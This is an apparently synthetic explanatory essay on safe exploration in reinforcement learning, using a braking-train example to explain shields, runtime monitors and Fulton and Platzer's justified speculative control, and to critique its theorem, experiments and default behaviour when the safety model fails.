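# Safe exploration beyond a learner's safety model: known-safe choices, speculation and recovery

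## What is a safety model, and what does it mean for a learner to leave it?

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of letting a program learn by trial and error without irreparable damage. One approach is to give the program a mathematical description of its environment and a proof that certain actions are safe if that description is right. The program can then explore those actions freely. But the description is always simpler than the world, and at some point it may stop matching it. The proof then no longer guarantees that any action is safe, though the program still has to act.

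### Learning by trial and error

The learner here uses reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and enters a new state, then repeats the cycle. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the goal as a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a number usually a little below 1.

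Q-learning is a simple algorithm of this kind. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After a step that leads from s to s′ and earns reward r, the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In a corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9, the last step comes to be worth 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81, as repeated visits spread the value backwards. The agent needs no model of the corridor, but it does need a lot of experience. The proof that the table converges to the right values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

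An agent has to divide its time between exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best so far, and exploration, which means trying other actions to find out what they do. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action once in twenty steps on average.

Learning by trial and error does no harm in a video game, but Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving better afterwards, and a surgical robot cannot undo a fatal mistake. They observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions excludes such cases by assuming that the loss from any one action is bounded, that the environment resets after each episode, or that the agent can get from any state to any other.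 An agent can safely try everything under these assumptions, but without them a single trial may do irreparable harm. Adding penalties to the reward is not enough, because the agent receives a penalty only after it has acted. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to be safe. An agent that must not find out which actions are catastrophic by taking them needs some knowledge from another source, and a safety model is one way to supply it.

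### A train that has to stop

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a small example that also works here. A train at position x, moving at speed v, must not pass a point e on the track. At the start of each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the controller either brakes, slowing the train at rate B, or accelerates it at rate A. Until the next cycle, the train follows the ordinary equations of motion and never rolls backwards. This is the whole safety model, which does not include weather or track gradients.

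A train braking at B from speed v needs v²/2B metres to stop. The proof turns on one condition:

x + v²/2B ≤ e

In words, the train could still stop in time if it braked now. Such a condition is an invariant if it holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true after every action the controller may take. The second requirement holds because v²/2B is never negative, so x cannot exceed e. The third is harder to check.

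Take v = 20 m/s, A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s. Braking to a halt takes 400/4 = 100 m. After one second of braking the train has covered 19 m and moves at 18 m/s, from which it needs another 81 m. The total is still 100 m, so braking preserves the invariant exactly. Accelerating costs more room. The train first travels for a whole cycle while gaining speed, and then has to stop from the higher speed, so the controller may accelerate only if

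x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

With the same figures, the three added terms are 20 m, 0.5 m and 110.25 m, so the train needs at least 130.75 m of free track before it may speed up.

Feng and colleagues write the claim as one formula, Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe. It means that whenever the train starts in a state satisfying the initial condition, it will not have passed e, however many times a control decision is followed by a stretch of motion. An engineer can prove the formula in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step.

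Now suppose the train has 90 m left at 20 m/s. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but an overrun is already certain. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous when the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Their example is a delivery drone on a grid, where wind may push it off course into a building. They find the dangerous cells by working backwards from the buildings. They start with the cells from which the wind can force a crash in one step, then add those from which it can force the drone into a cell already found, and repeat until there are no new cells to add. From any remaining cell, the drone always has an action that keeps it within the remaining cells, whichever way the wind blows. These cells play the same role as the train's invariant.

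Ordinary exploration looks reckless compared with these figures, even in an agent that has learned its task. Suppose the train is exactly 100 m from e and moving at 20 m/s, so that it has to brake continuously for ten seconds. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has already learned to brake here will still accelerate at one decision in twenty, on average. Its chance of getting through all ten decisions without accelerating is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it runs past e about 40% of the time.

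### What the proof leaves to learning

A known-safe action is one that the safety model certifies in the current state. At 20 m/s with 110 m left, braking is the only one, but with 200 m left, accelerating is known-safe too. Both are then equally safe, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either, but accelerating first makes for a much better train service. A controller that brakes at once stops 100 m short of e, while one that accelerates for three seconds reaches 23 m/s with 135.5 m left. Speeding up again would need 167.5 m, so it brakes and stops 3.25 m before e.

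Fulton and Platzer stress in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that verification establishes that a set of actions is safe, but usually doesn't establish which of them is most efficient. The system can learn this from rewards based on speed, energy use or passenger comfort. Known-safe optimisation means learning which of the known-safe actions earns the most reward.

A shield restricts the learner to the certified set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions. A shield can let the learner choose only from that set, or it can let the learner choose first and replace a forbidden action before it takes effect. Replacement is easier to add to existing software, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that the learner must then credit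 the reward to the substituted action, or it will learn incorrectly.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee normally requires the agent to try everything infinitely often, but a shielded agent can converge without trying the actions the shield blocks. As long as the shield stays fixed, the shield and environment together form another environment of the same mathematical type, so the usual convergence results apply and the agent converges on the best policy within the permitted set. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, where a second drone might do anything to cause a collision, the shielded agent never collided and learned its delivery route in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent took to reach a similar reward.

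Caution can lower a learner's reward, though. In their second simulation, wind displaced the drone 5% of the time. A shield that tolerated no risk sent it the long way round a building, and its final reward was lower than with shields that accepted a 3% or 5% chance of a crash within 20 steps. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how bad a crash would be. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a paper on self-driving cars and similar machines, Fulton and Platzer argue for considering every possible outcome unless probable safety is good enough, since a disturbance that occurs 5% of the time may well occur during a long drive. Their model of a car lets any disturbance between two bounds act on the acceleration, and computes the stopping distance with the worst one. A safety model of this kind has to allow for what happens but doesn't have to predict it, so a surprising gust within the bounds is still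 on-model.

Two runtime tests apply the safety model to the moving train. The controller monitor checks whether the safety model permits a proposed action, so it can stop the action before it happens. For the train, it returns true for braking, and for accelerating only with enough track ahead. The model monitor checks whether the safety model allows the last transition, which consists of the state before, the action and the state after. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, for example, the train should be moving at 18 m/s and be 19 m further on. This monitor can only detect a disallowed transition after it has happened. Fulton and Platzer derive both tests from the verified model using ModelPlex, a tool that also proves the tests correct.

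### Three ways of being outside the model

Feng and colleagues point out that a shield extracted from a proof needs an accurate model of every safety-relevant aspect of the system. The modelled region consists of the states and transitions for which the train, drone or car has such a model, and a learner can be outside it in more than one way.

The state may be unfamiliar, as when a tree has fallen across the track 60 m ahead, well before e. The model has no variable for trees, so its certificate applies only to a clear track. Which states are unfamiliar depends on where the safety model came from. Equations of motion cover speeds at which nobody has driven the train, provided the physics stays the same. A model built from data is weakest in states the agent has not visited. Brorholt and colleagues start out knowing which transitions are possible and estimate their probabilities by counting,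 so the estimates for an action their agent has seldom tried span a wide range. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The action can also be new when the state is ordinary. Suppose that the train, with 125 m left at 20 m/s, could also coast. Coasting for one second uses 20 m, and the train then needs 100 m to stop, so 120 m would be enough. Coasting is safe here if the model is right, but the verified controller does not include it and no certificate covers it. An engineer can fix this by extending the proof, without testing the train. But if the new action is to use an emergency brake whose force nobody has measured, the engineer has no data to calculate from, so somebody will have to try the brake.

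The worst case is when the state and action are both familiar but the dynamics differ from the model, as when greasy rails make the brakes deliver less than B. The controller monitor still returns true, because it compares the proposed action only with the model. Only the model monitor can detect the discrepancy, and it can't do so until the train has begun to brake.

Wibowo (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a finer division for reinforcement learning in general, splitting one step of interaction into five components that can change separately: the initial states, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. Researchers often describe a method as robust after testing it under only a few such changes, which leaves the scope of the claim unclear. From inside the cab,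 the changes can also be hard to tell apart. If the model predicts that a second of braking will reduce speed by 2 m/s, a speedometer that reads 10% low will show a reduction of only 1.8 m/s, much as weak brakes would.

Being off-model is different from being in danger. Brakes stronger than B also take the train off-model, but they help it stop sooner. The train with 90 m left at 20 m/s is still on-model, and the model correctly predicts that it will overrun.

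An agent speculates when it takes an action that no valid certificate covers. The distinction between speculation and known-safe optimisation goes back to Fulton and Platzer. Their algorithm, justified speculative control, restricts the agent to certified actions but lifts that restriction when the model monitor fails. They note that the safety guarantee is then lost unless something bounds how far the world departs from the model. There can still be good reasons to speculate. A shield that is too cautious may block exploration altogether, as Brorholt and colleagues point out, and the agent then cannot collect the data that would have shown the shield was too cautious.

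Speculation is also different from exploration. A train that tries accelerating for the first time with 200 m left is exploring, and it has a proof that this is safe. A train that brakes at the usual place on rails that have turned greasy since yesterday is speculating, even though it is trying nothing new. Its safety certificate is invalid because it relies on the wrong braking strength, and the train can't detect this until the next speed reading.

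## How does justified speculative control work, and what did its tests show?

The next speed reading gives the first sign of trouble for the train on greasy rails. In justified speculative control (JSC), which Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, that reading determines whether the agent is still restricted to known-safe actions. Fulton and Platzer say JSC differs from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning in two ways. It uses a computer-checked proof to determine which actions count as safe, where other methods relied on more ad hoc knowledge. It also separates known-safe optimisation from speculation, a distinction they call crucial for deciding when to allow speculation and how much.

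### One pass through the loop

JSC wraps around an ordinary reinforcement learning program and uses two of its functions. One picks an action from whatever set it receives, and the other learns from the result. There is no previous transition at the start, so the model monitor passes by convention and the agent begins under the restriction. Each control cycle then runs as follows:

1. Apply the model monitor to the last transition.
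2. If the monitor passes, let the learner pick from the actions that the controller monitor permits in the current state. If it fails, let the learner pick from all actions.
3. Take the action and observe the new state.
4. Let the learner update itself from what happened.

Writing CM for the controller monitor and MM for the model monitor, the agent may take action u at step i if

CM(u, sᵢ) or not MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

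When the train is moving at 20 m/s with 110 m left, the safety model certifies only braking. If the brakes deliver their 2 m/s², a second later the train is moving at 18 m/s with 91 m left, and the model monitor passes. Accelerating from there would need 108.75 m, so the learner can again choose only braking.

Now suppose the train crosses a greasy patch during that second and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². It is then moving at 19 m/s with 90.5 m left. This motion fails the model monitor's check, so JSC allows the train to accelerate again, even though accelerating and then stopping would take 119.5 m. The algorithm doesn't favour accelerating. The learner chooses based on its past experience, and in the basic version it still pursues its ordinary reward for speed or comfort.

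The test checks only the most recent transition. If that transition doesn't fit the model, the next decision is unrestricted. The restriction returns once a transition fits the model again.

The printed pseudo-code contains a mistake that matters to anyone implementing it. It sets a do-nothing action before the loop and passes that action to the model monitor in every cycle, so the monitor never receives the action the agent took. The paper's formal definition uses the last action, which is clearly what was intended. The same listing reappears in *Safe AI for CPS*, where Fulton and Platzer summarise the method.

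### The theorem and its condition

The main theorem assumes a proven safety formula of the kind used for the train, Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe, and an accurately modelled environment. Under these assumptions, every state a JSC learner reaches while exploring is safe. Fulton and Platzer call an environment accurately modelled if, in every state, every action that Ctrl permits leads to a state that the equations in Plant allow. The model may therefore be wrong about actions that Ctrl never permits. For example, a train whose emergency brake doesn't behave as modelled still meets the condition if Ctrl never permits its use.

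This condition is missing from the formal statement of the theorem, though it appears in the theorem's title and in the sentences just before and after the theorem. The reader has to add it, because the theorem is false without it. The greasy patch is a counterexample.

Fulton and Platzer leave their proof to a technical report, but Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) write out the argument for a closely related algorithm in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. The proof of the safety formula provides an invariant, J, which for the train is x + v²/2B ≤ e.

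The rest of the proof is by induction. The first state satisfies J. Suppose the current state also satisfies J and the last transition passed the model monitor. JSC then lets the learner choose only actions that the controller monitor permits, so Ctrl allows whichever action it chooses. Because the model of the environment is accurate, the motion that follows is a valid run of Plant. One round of Ctrl followed by Plant preserves J, so the next state also satisfies J. The new transition passes the model monitor too, so JSC keeps restricting the learner's actions and the same argument applies to the next step. Since J implies Safe, the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

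The argument does not depend on learning, so it also holds for a learner that picks at random among the permitted actions. The theorem therefore covers any reinforcement learning algorithm and holds from the first step of training. Fulton and Platzer also extend the theorem to the policy that the engineer extracts at the end of training, if it has a known-safe fallback policy.

One step of the induction requires both an accurate model and a model monitor that passes every transition the model allows. Fulton and Platzer mention that the monitors ModelPlex produces can be conservative, meaning they sometimes give false alarms. In a system that responds to an alarm by braking, a false alarm only causes a delay, but in JSC it lifts the restriction, so the learner may take an uncertified action even though the model is right. Sensor noise could have the same effect, but Fulton and Platzer exclude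 it by assuming that the agent observes the entire state directly.

### JSCQ: a reward for getting back

A model monitor returns only true or false, so after a failure the learner can't tell from it whether the next action made matters better or worse. Fulton and Platzer therefore turn the monitor's conditions into a number that measures how far the system is from the modelled environment. In a variant called JSCQ, the learner's objective changes from efficiency to reducing this distance whenever the model monitor fails, so the learner tries to get back to the modelled region. When the monitor passes, JSCQ works like JSC.

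In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe the number as the error between the model's prediction and the sensor readings. After the second on greasy rails, the train is 1 m/s faster and half a metre further along than predicted, so the error is small but not zero.

A learner can keep its prediction errors small and still be unsafe. Suppose the brakes have permanently worn to half their strength, while the engine works normally. Each second of braking now produces an error of 1 m/s, while accelerating produces none. A learner rewarded only for small errors would prefer to accelerate, and it would drive past e while behaving just as the model predicts. The learner also has to discover how to get back by trial and error, with no certificate for any of the trials. Fulton and Platzer offer no theorem for JSCQ, so the case for it rests on their simulations.

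### The cruise-control simulation

The simulated task is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. Fulton and Platzer describe the situation with two numbers, the gap between the cars and their relative velocity, which is negative when the follower is catching up. The follower can fall back, close up or hold its relative velocity. Their safety model always permits falling back. It permits closing up only if the follower could still avoid a collision after a full control cycle of doing so, much like the train's test for accelerating. It permits holding only when the relative velocity is zero. If A is the rate at which the follower can change the relative velocity by falling back, the invariant is

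gap ≥ (relative velocity)²/2A

Q-learning has a smaller table to fill when it uses two relative numbers instead of separate positions and speeds. Fulton and Platzer add that the relative numbers make the system more likely to return to a modelled state after a disturbance.

They trained JSC and plain Q-learning for 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps. They ran each learned policy from every possible start state except those from which even the hardest braking would end in a crash. A run could end in a crash, in steady following, or with the follower losing the leader because it braked too often. In a second set of runs, a disturbance that the safety model does not allow for reduced the gap by two units with a probability of 5%. The table shows the number of start states that led to each outcome.

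| Disturbance | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: falls behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: falls behind | Q-learning: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| None | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
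| 5% | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Without disturbances, no start state led to a crash under JSC, and Fulton and Platzer report that it never entered an unsafe state during training either. The theorem guarantees this for an accurately modelled environment, so these results mainly check that the software behaves as the proof assumes.

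Fulton and Platzer write that JSC had significantly fewer fall-behind states than plain Q-learning and more steady ones. Their numbers support only the second claim. After 1,000 steps, JSC had fallen behind the leader from 12,559 of 12,848 start states, nearly six times as many as plain Q-learning. The restriction turned most of the crashes into fall-behind states and only a few into steady ones. The safety model makes this easy because it always permits falling back. As Fulton and Platzer note, a controller could satisfy it by increasing the gap forever.

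JSC achieved more steady runs than plain Q-learning, 289 against 42, which Fulton and Platzer take as a sign that it learns more efficiently. But 289 is only 2.2% of the start states, and a hundred times as much training raised the share to just 3.7%. Plain Q-learning is also a weak baseline. It had hardly learned the task after 100,000 steps, since it still crashed from more than four fifths of the start states.

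A later experiment gives better evidence that a restricted learner can also do its job well. Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to follow a leader car from images. They kept the controller monitor but left out the model monitor, assuming that the model was right and that their object detector located each car to within a known error. The restricted learner took no unsafe actions during training and ended with a reward of 967, while the same algorithm without the restriction took 13,983 unsafe actions and ended with 529. These figures are medians over at least four training runs. The cars, the verified model and the learning algorithm all differ from those of 2018, so the result doesn't explain why JSC fell behind so often, but it does show that a learner restricted to certified actions need not drive too cautiously.

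### What happened under disturbance

With the 5% disturbance, JSC had between three and seven crashing start states, and plain Q-learning had more than 10,000. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of the JSC crashes to the injected faults and conclude that JSC can control reasonably well when the environment differs slightly from the model. (They give the number of possible start states as 20,000, though each row of their results adds up to 12,848. The missing ones may be those that no policy could have saved.)

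The low crash count is weaker evidence about speculation than it looks. Under the JSC policies, the follower fell so far behind that it lost the leader in runs from about 97% of the start states. Suddenly losing two units of the gap does little harm when the gap is wide, so many of these runs would probably have ended without a crash even if the agent had speculated badly.

The disturbance is also brief. After a jolt causes one transition that doesn't fit the model, the agent makes one unrestricted decision, and the restriction returns if the next transition fits. If jolts occur independently at each step, speculation lasts barely more than one decision on average at a rate of 5%, and two decisions at a rate of 50%. The simulation therefore tests recovery from isolated shocks, but doesn't show how JSC would handle a lasting fault, such as worn brakes, where the agent might have to speculate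 for minutes.

Fulton and Platzer also compared JSC with JSCQ as the disturbance became more frequent, again counting the start states that led to a crash.

| Disturbance | JSC | JSCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

They conclude that the two methods perform equally well when disturbances are small and that JSCQ begins to do better as they increase. The counts are too close to establish this. Even if every crash were an independent chance event, the difference between 41 and 34 would have a standard error of about 8.7 (√75), which is more than the difference itself. The crashes are not independent, because every start state in a condition uses the same learned policy, and one bad entry in its table can cause a cluster of crashes. At the 5% rate, changing only the length of training moved JSC's count between three and seven, a larger spread than the gap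 between JSC and JSCQ at either 5% or 25%. All three comparisons favour JSCQ, but if the methods were equally good, that would still happen by chance about one time in eight.

The last row is also in doubt. Fulton and Platzer's slides for a talk on the work give JSCQ 24 crashing start states at 50%, not 34. With 24, the difference from JSC would be about twice its standard error and would deserve more attention. Neither document explains the discrepancy.

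Repeating the training many times with different random seeds would show whether JSCQ helps in this simulator, but not whether it helps with other faults. Every disturbance tested was a jump in position, and the model could describe the system again one step later. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary but promising, and the evidence supports "preliminary" better than "promising".

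### Two gaps in the guarantee

The first gap is that the theorem doesn't cover anything that happens off-model. Once the model monitor fails, JSC treats all actions alike, including those that the controller monitor would have rejected a moment earlier. In the slides, Fulton and Platzer write that "Unsafe speculation is justified when model deviates from reality". "Justified" here means that the agent has a reason to leave the verified set, not that anyone has shown the new action to be safe. Fulton and Platzer (2019) later introduced a method that maintains several models at once in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, where they acknowledged that no earlier approach, including JSC, gave formal guarantees once the modelling assumptions failed.

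The second gap appears when the model becomes accurate again. The train that has just crossed the greasy patch is moving at 19 m/s with 90.5 m left. It is still inside the invariant, though only by 25 cm, because full braking would stop it in 90.25 m. But the model monitor has failed, so JSC has lifted its restriction on the learner. Suppose the learner now accelerates. The rails are dry again, so a second later the train is moving at 20 m/s with 71 m left, exactly as the model predicts. The model monitor passes and JSC restores the restriction. The controller monitor permits braking, as it always does for this train. The train now needs 100 m to stop, so it passes e at nearly 11 m/s, even though it brakes just as predicted and the model monitor passes in every remaining cycle.

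This can happen even if the learner makes no bad choice. Suppose a follower is catching up at 4 units per second with a gap of 5 units, and can reduce its closing speed by 2 units per second every second. It needs 4 units to avoid a collision, so it is inside the invariant. If a disturbance then cuts the gap to 3 units, the follower will hit the leader even if it falls back as hard as it can, although every transition after the disturbance fits the model.

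The two monitors check that each step is legal, but a legal step preserves J only if J held before it. The train left the invariant when it accelerated, so the induction no longer applied to the legal steps that followed. Fulton and Platzer correctly say that the current state is safe if the model monitor has passed at every step since the start, but the algorithm checks only the latest step when it decides whether to trust the model again.

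A simple repair is to test the invariant as well. If the last transition fits the model and the current state satisfies J, the induction can start again from that state, and the guarantee holds for as long as the environment stays accurately modelled. For the train, this takes one extra comparison per cycle. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) used such an invariant test for a car on a motorway, but in place of the model monitor, which would have switched off JSC's restriction in most of the state space. An invariant test alone doesn't detect when the environment departs from the model. For example, a train at 20 m/s with 110 m left passes the test even if its brakes have worn to half strength and it needs 200 m to stop.

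Some controller monitors already contain part of the repair. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives a monitor for a car approaching an obstacle, which permits braking only if the car has enough room to stop. Outside the invariant it permits nothing, so the problem no longer goes unnoticed. But if the last transition fitted the model, JSC then leaves the learner with no available action. In the formal definition, the learning process ends there, while the car is still moving towards the obstacle.

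## Should known-safe choices and speculation follow different rules?

JSC restricts the learner while the model monitor passes and lifts the restriction when it fails. Fulton and Platzer defend this difference in only a few sentences. Written out in full, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. While the safety model is accurate, the proof covers every permitted action.
2. The learner can therefore explore the permitted actions freely, and reward alone can decide among them.
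3. When the model is wrong, the proof is void, so enforcing its limits no longer guarantees safety.
4. Those limits may also forbid the only action that would prevent an accident.
5. So the risk an agent may take has to depend on whether the model is accurate. When it isn't, the agent may take any action.

The last step combines two separate conclusions: that the agent needs a different rule outside its safety model, and that this rule should have no limits. JSC implements the second, which is much harder to defend.

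### Why reward can decide on-model

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of the claim about reward. In its setting, the probability of failure must be exactly zero, and a safety filter sits between the agent and the world. Like a shield, the filter passes some actions and replaces the rest. A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. A learner behind a perfect filter never fails during training, and in the long run it can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The filter leaves every such policy unchanged and turns any other policy into one that never fails, so searching among filtered policies is the same as searching among safe ones.

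If the train can only brake or accelerate for a full cycle, its test for accelerating is a perfect filter, since it blocks acceleration only when the train could no longer stop in time. If the train can also coast, the filter is imperfect because the verified controller excludes coasting even where it is safe. The proof is still valid, but the best certified policy may get less reward than the best safe one.

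Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal among pillars or to race around a circle inside four walls. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and blocked the action if the robot did not stop safely. Across five training runs per task, the robot never hit anything, and it earned at least as much reward as robots trained without a filter. But the filter could predict the robot's motion correctly throughout, so the experiment supports only the half of the argument about situations where the safety model is accurate.

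### What a void proof leaves standing

Suppose the model monitor has just failed and the train is moving at 20 m/s with 120 m left. The model is based on brakes that deliver 2 m/s², so it rules out accelerating. Whether that restriction still makes sense depends on the brakes' actual strength.

| True braking strength | Track needed if the train brakes now | Track needed if it accelerates first | Safe with 120 m left |
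|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 94 m | Both |
| 2 m/s² (as modelled) | 100 m | 130.75 m | Braking only |
| 1.9 m/s² | 105.3 m | 136.6 m | Braking only |
| 1.6 m/s² | 125 m | 158.3 m | Neither |

If the brakes deliver 3 m/s², the old limit only delays the train slightly. After one second of braking, the train is moving at 17 m/s with 101.5 m left. Even the old test, which requires 98.5 m at that speed, then allows the train to accelerate.

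If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s², braking still stops the train almost 15 m before e. But JSC has lifted the limit, and if the learner accelerates for one second before braking, the train passes e at nearly 8 m/s.

The proof no longer guarantees that either braking or accelerating is safe, but losing it is not evidence that accelerating, the forbidden action, is safe. Braking is still more likely to end well. Accelerating is safe here only if the brakes deliver at least 2.22 m/s², while braking requires only 1.67 m/s², so braking is safe whenever accelerating is.

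The failed transition also contains evidence about whether the brakes are strong or weak. In the last second, the train lost 3 m/s if they are strong and 1.9 m/s if they are weak. The model monitor discards this difference, so JSC responds the same way in both cases.

The old limits can still rule out the only action that could prevent an accident. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s², so ordinary braking takes the train 5 m past e, but the train also has an untested emergency brake that would save it if it delivered at least 1.67 m/s². The agent then has a good reason to try the emergency brake, even though the proof didn't cover it.

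That reason applies to the emergency brake, though, not to accelerating. It also depends on evidence that ordinary braking is about to fail. The train can use its last speed reading to estimate whether this will happen. A failed model monitor doesn't provide that evidence, because the monitor also fails at 1.9 m/s², when ordinary braking would be enough.

### Choosing a default

An engineer has to decide in advance what the agent will do when its model fails. The table compares six options for the train in the two cases where the brakes are weak.

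| Default when the model fails | Brakes at 1.9 m/s² | Brakes at 1.6 m/s², emergency brake untested |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | May accelerate and overrun | May try the emergency brake, but may also accelerate |
| Choice aimed at returning to the model | May accelerate, since the engine still behaves as modelled | Same |
| Fallback policy (full ordinary braking) | Stops 14.7 m before e | Overruns by 5 m |
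| Old limits with added margin | Brakes and stops | Overruns by 5 m |
| Stopping | Brakes and stops | Overruns by 5 m |
| Asking a human | Stops, if the train brakes while it waits | The human may order the emergency brake |

Free choice leaves every possible escape available, but Fulton and Platzer describe it in *Safe AI for CPS* as only a best-effort attempt. It relies on the learner's own estimates, which are worst for the actions that have just become available. While the restriction was in force, the learner never accelerated when it was travelling at 20 m/s with 120 m left, so in a Q-learning table the entry for that action still holds its initial value. Programmers often set all the initial values high to encourage exploration, and such a learner would try the previously forbidden action first.

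Aiming at return, as JSCQ does, gives the learner a better goal but doesn't improve its knowledge of untried actions. The goal can also mislead the learner, as in the earlier example of worn brakes.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, adopt the opposite rule to JSC, taking control away from the learner when the model becomes doubtful. Their model allows for an unknown force within a range. The system uses measurements in flight to keep updating the probability that the force is within that range. The learner flies the vehicle while this probability stays above a threshold and the vehicle is inside its safe set. Otherwise a precomputed safe controller takes over.

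They tested the rule on a small four-rotor drone that was learning to follow a path up and down near the floor. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan that disturbed the drone more strongly the lower it flew. The drone hit the ground several times without the probability check. When the check was used, the safe controller took over as soon as the measurements stopped matching the model, and the drone stayed out of the disturbed air.

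Fisac and colleagues also prove that a doubtful model can still provide a probabilistic guarantee. If the force is within the assumed range with probability q, the safe controller keeps the drone's computed safety margin from shrinking with probability at least q. The true probability may be higher because some forces outside the range push the drone in a helpful direction. The result is local, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that it does not ensure safety over a whole flight. But it gives a reason to keep using the safe controller when its model is in doubt, and JSC has no comparable result for free choice.

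The fan test suited this rule because flying upwards moved the drone away from both the floor and the fan. The safe controller is also derived from the same equations as the guarantee, so a motor that had lost power could make both fail. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise let their agent experiment in familiar states and hand control to a baseline policy in unfamiliar ones.

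Keeping the old limits with added margin preserves a guarantee if an engineer can bound the fault. Suppose the brakes are never more than 10% weaker than modelled. The train must then plan for braking at 1.8 m/s², so it needs to allow 111.1 m to brake from 20 m/s and 143 m if it accelerates first. But the margin may come too late if the agent adds it only after the alarm. A train at 20 m/s with 105 m left satisfies the original invariant but cannot stop in time if its brakes deliver only 1.9 m/s².

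For this train, stopping is the fallback policy. Other machines can't rely on stopping. In another of Fisac and colleagues' tests, the drone began in mid-air with all its learned settings at zero, so it did nothing and fell. The safe controller had to apply full thrust to keep it off the floor.

Asking a human takes time, and a train that brakes at 1.9 m/s² must start braking within about 0.7 seconds, so it needs one of the other defaults while it waits for an answer.

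Judging by these cases, a tested fallback is a better default than free choice. The agent should speculate only when it has evidence that the fallback will fail, and then only with actions that might help. It would still follow a different rule outside its safety model, but with much less freedom than JSC allows.

### The case for one rule throughout

Many researchers would reject the two-rule design. An agent is never certain that its model is right, and its uncertainty can vary by degree, so these researchers would include that uncertainty in the objective from the start and let the agent choose whatever scores best. The agent's behaviour then changes gradually as the discrepancy between its model and its observations grows.

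Bayesian reinforcement learning is the purest version of using one rule for both exploring and exploiting. The agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities after every observation, and plans as if its beliefs were part of the state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that such an agent takes the action that maximises expected reward over the whole period, averaged over the environments it considers possible, rather than switching between exploring and exploiting. It may choose an action for the reward it brings or for the information it reveals.

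A Bayesian train that assigns a 5% probability to weak brakes has a reason to test them early, with 400 m of track ahead, when testing does no harm. A JSC train, which follows the two-rule design, has no such reason, because its on-model objective ignores the chance that the model is wrong. It may run at 20 m/s until exactly 100 m are left and only then discover that its brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² and that it needs 105.3 m to stop, when no rule for what to do next can stop it in time.

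The sharp switch also causes problems when the model is only slightly wrong. If the proof assumes braking at 2 m/s², brakes that deliver 1.99 m/s² void it as completely as brakes that deliver 1 m/s². A strict model monitor would therefore lift every restriction over a discrepancy of half a percent. Prebet and colleagues dropped the model monitor from their car for a similar reason.

Maximising the average return is not cautious enough when a rare outcome is terrible. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose braking scores 0 and accelerating scores 1, but there is a 1% chance that the brakes are too weak, in which case accelerating leads to an overrun and scores −50. Accelerating scores 0.49 on average, so an agent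 that maximises the average accelerates. With α at 5%, overruns make up a fifth of the worst outcomes, so accelerating has a CVaR of −9.2 and the agent brakes.

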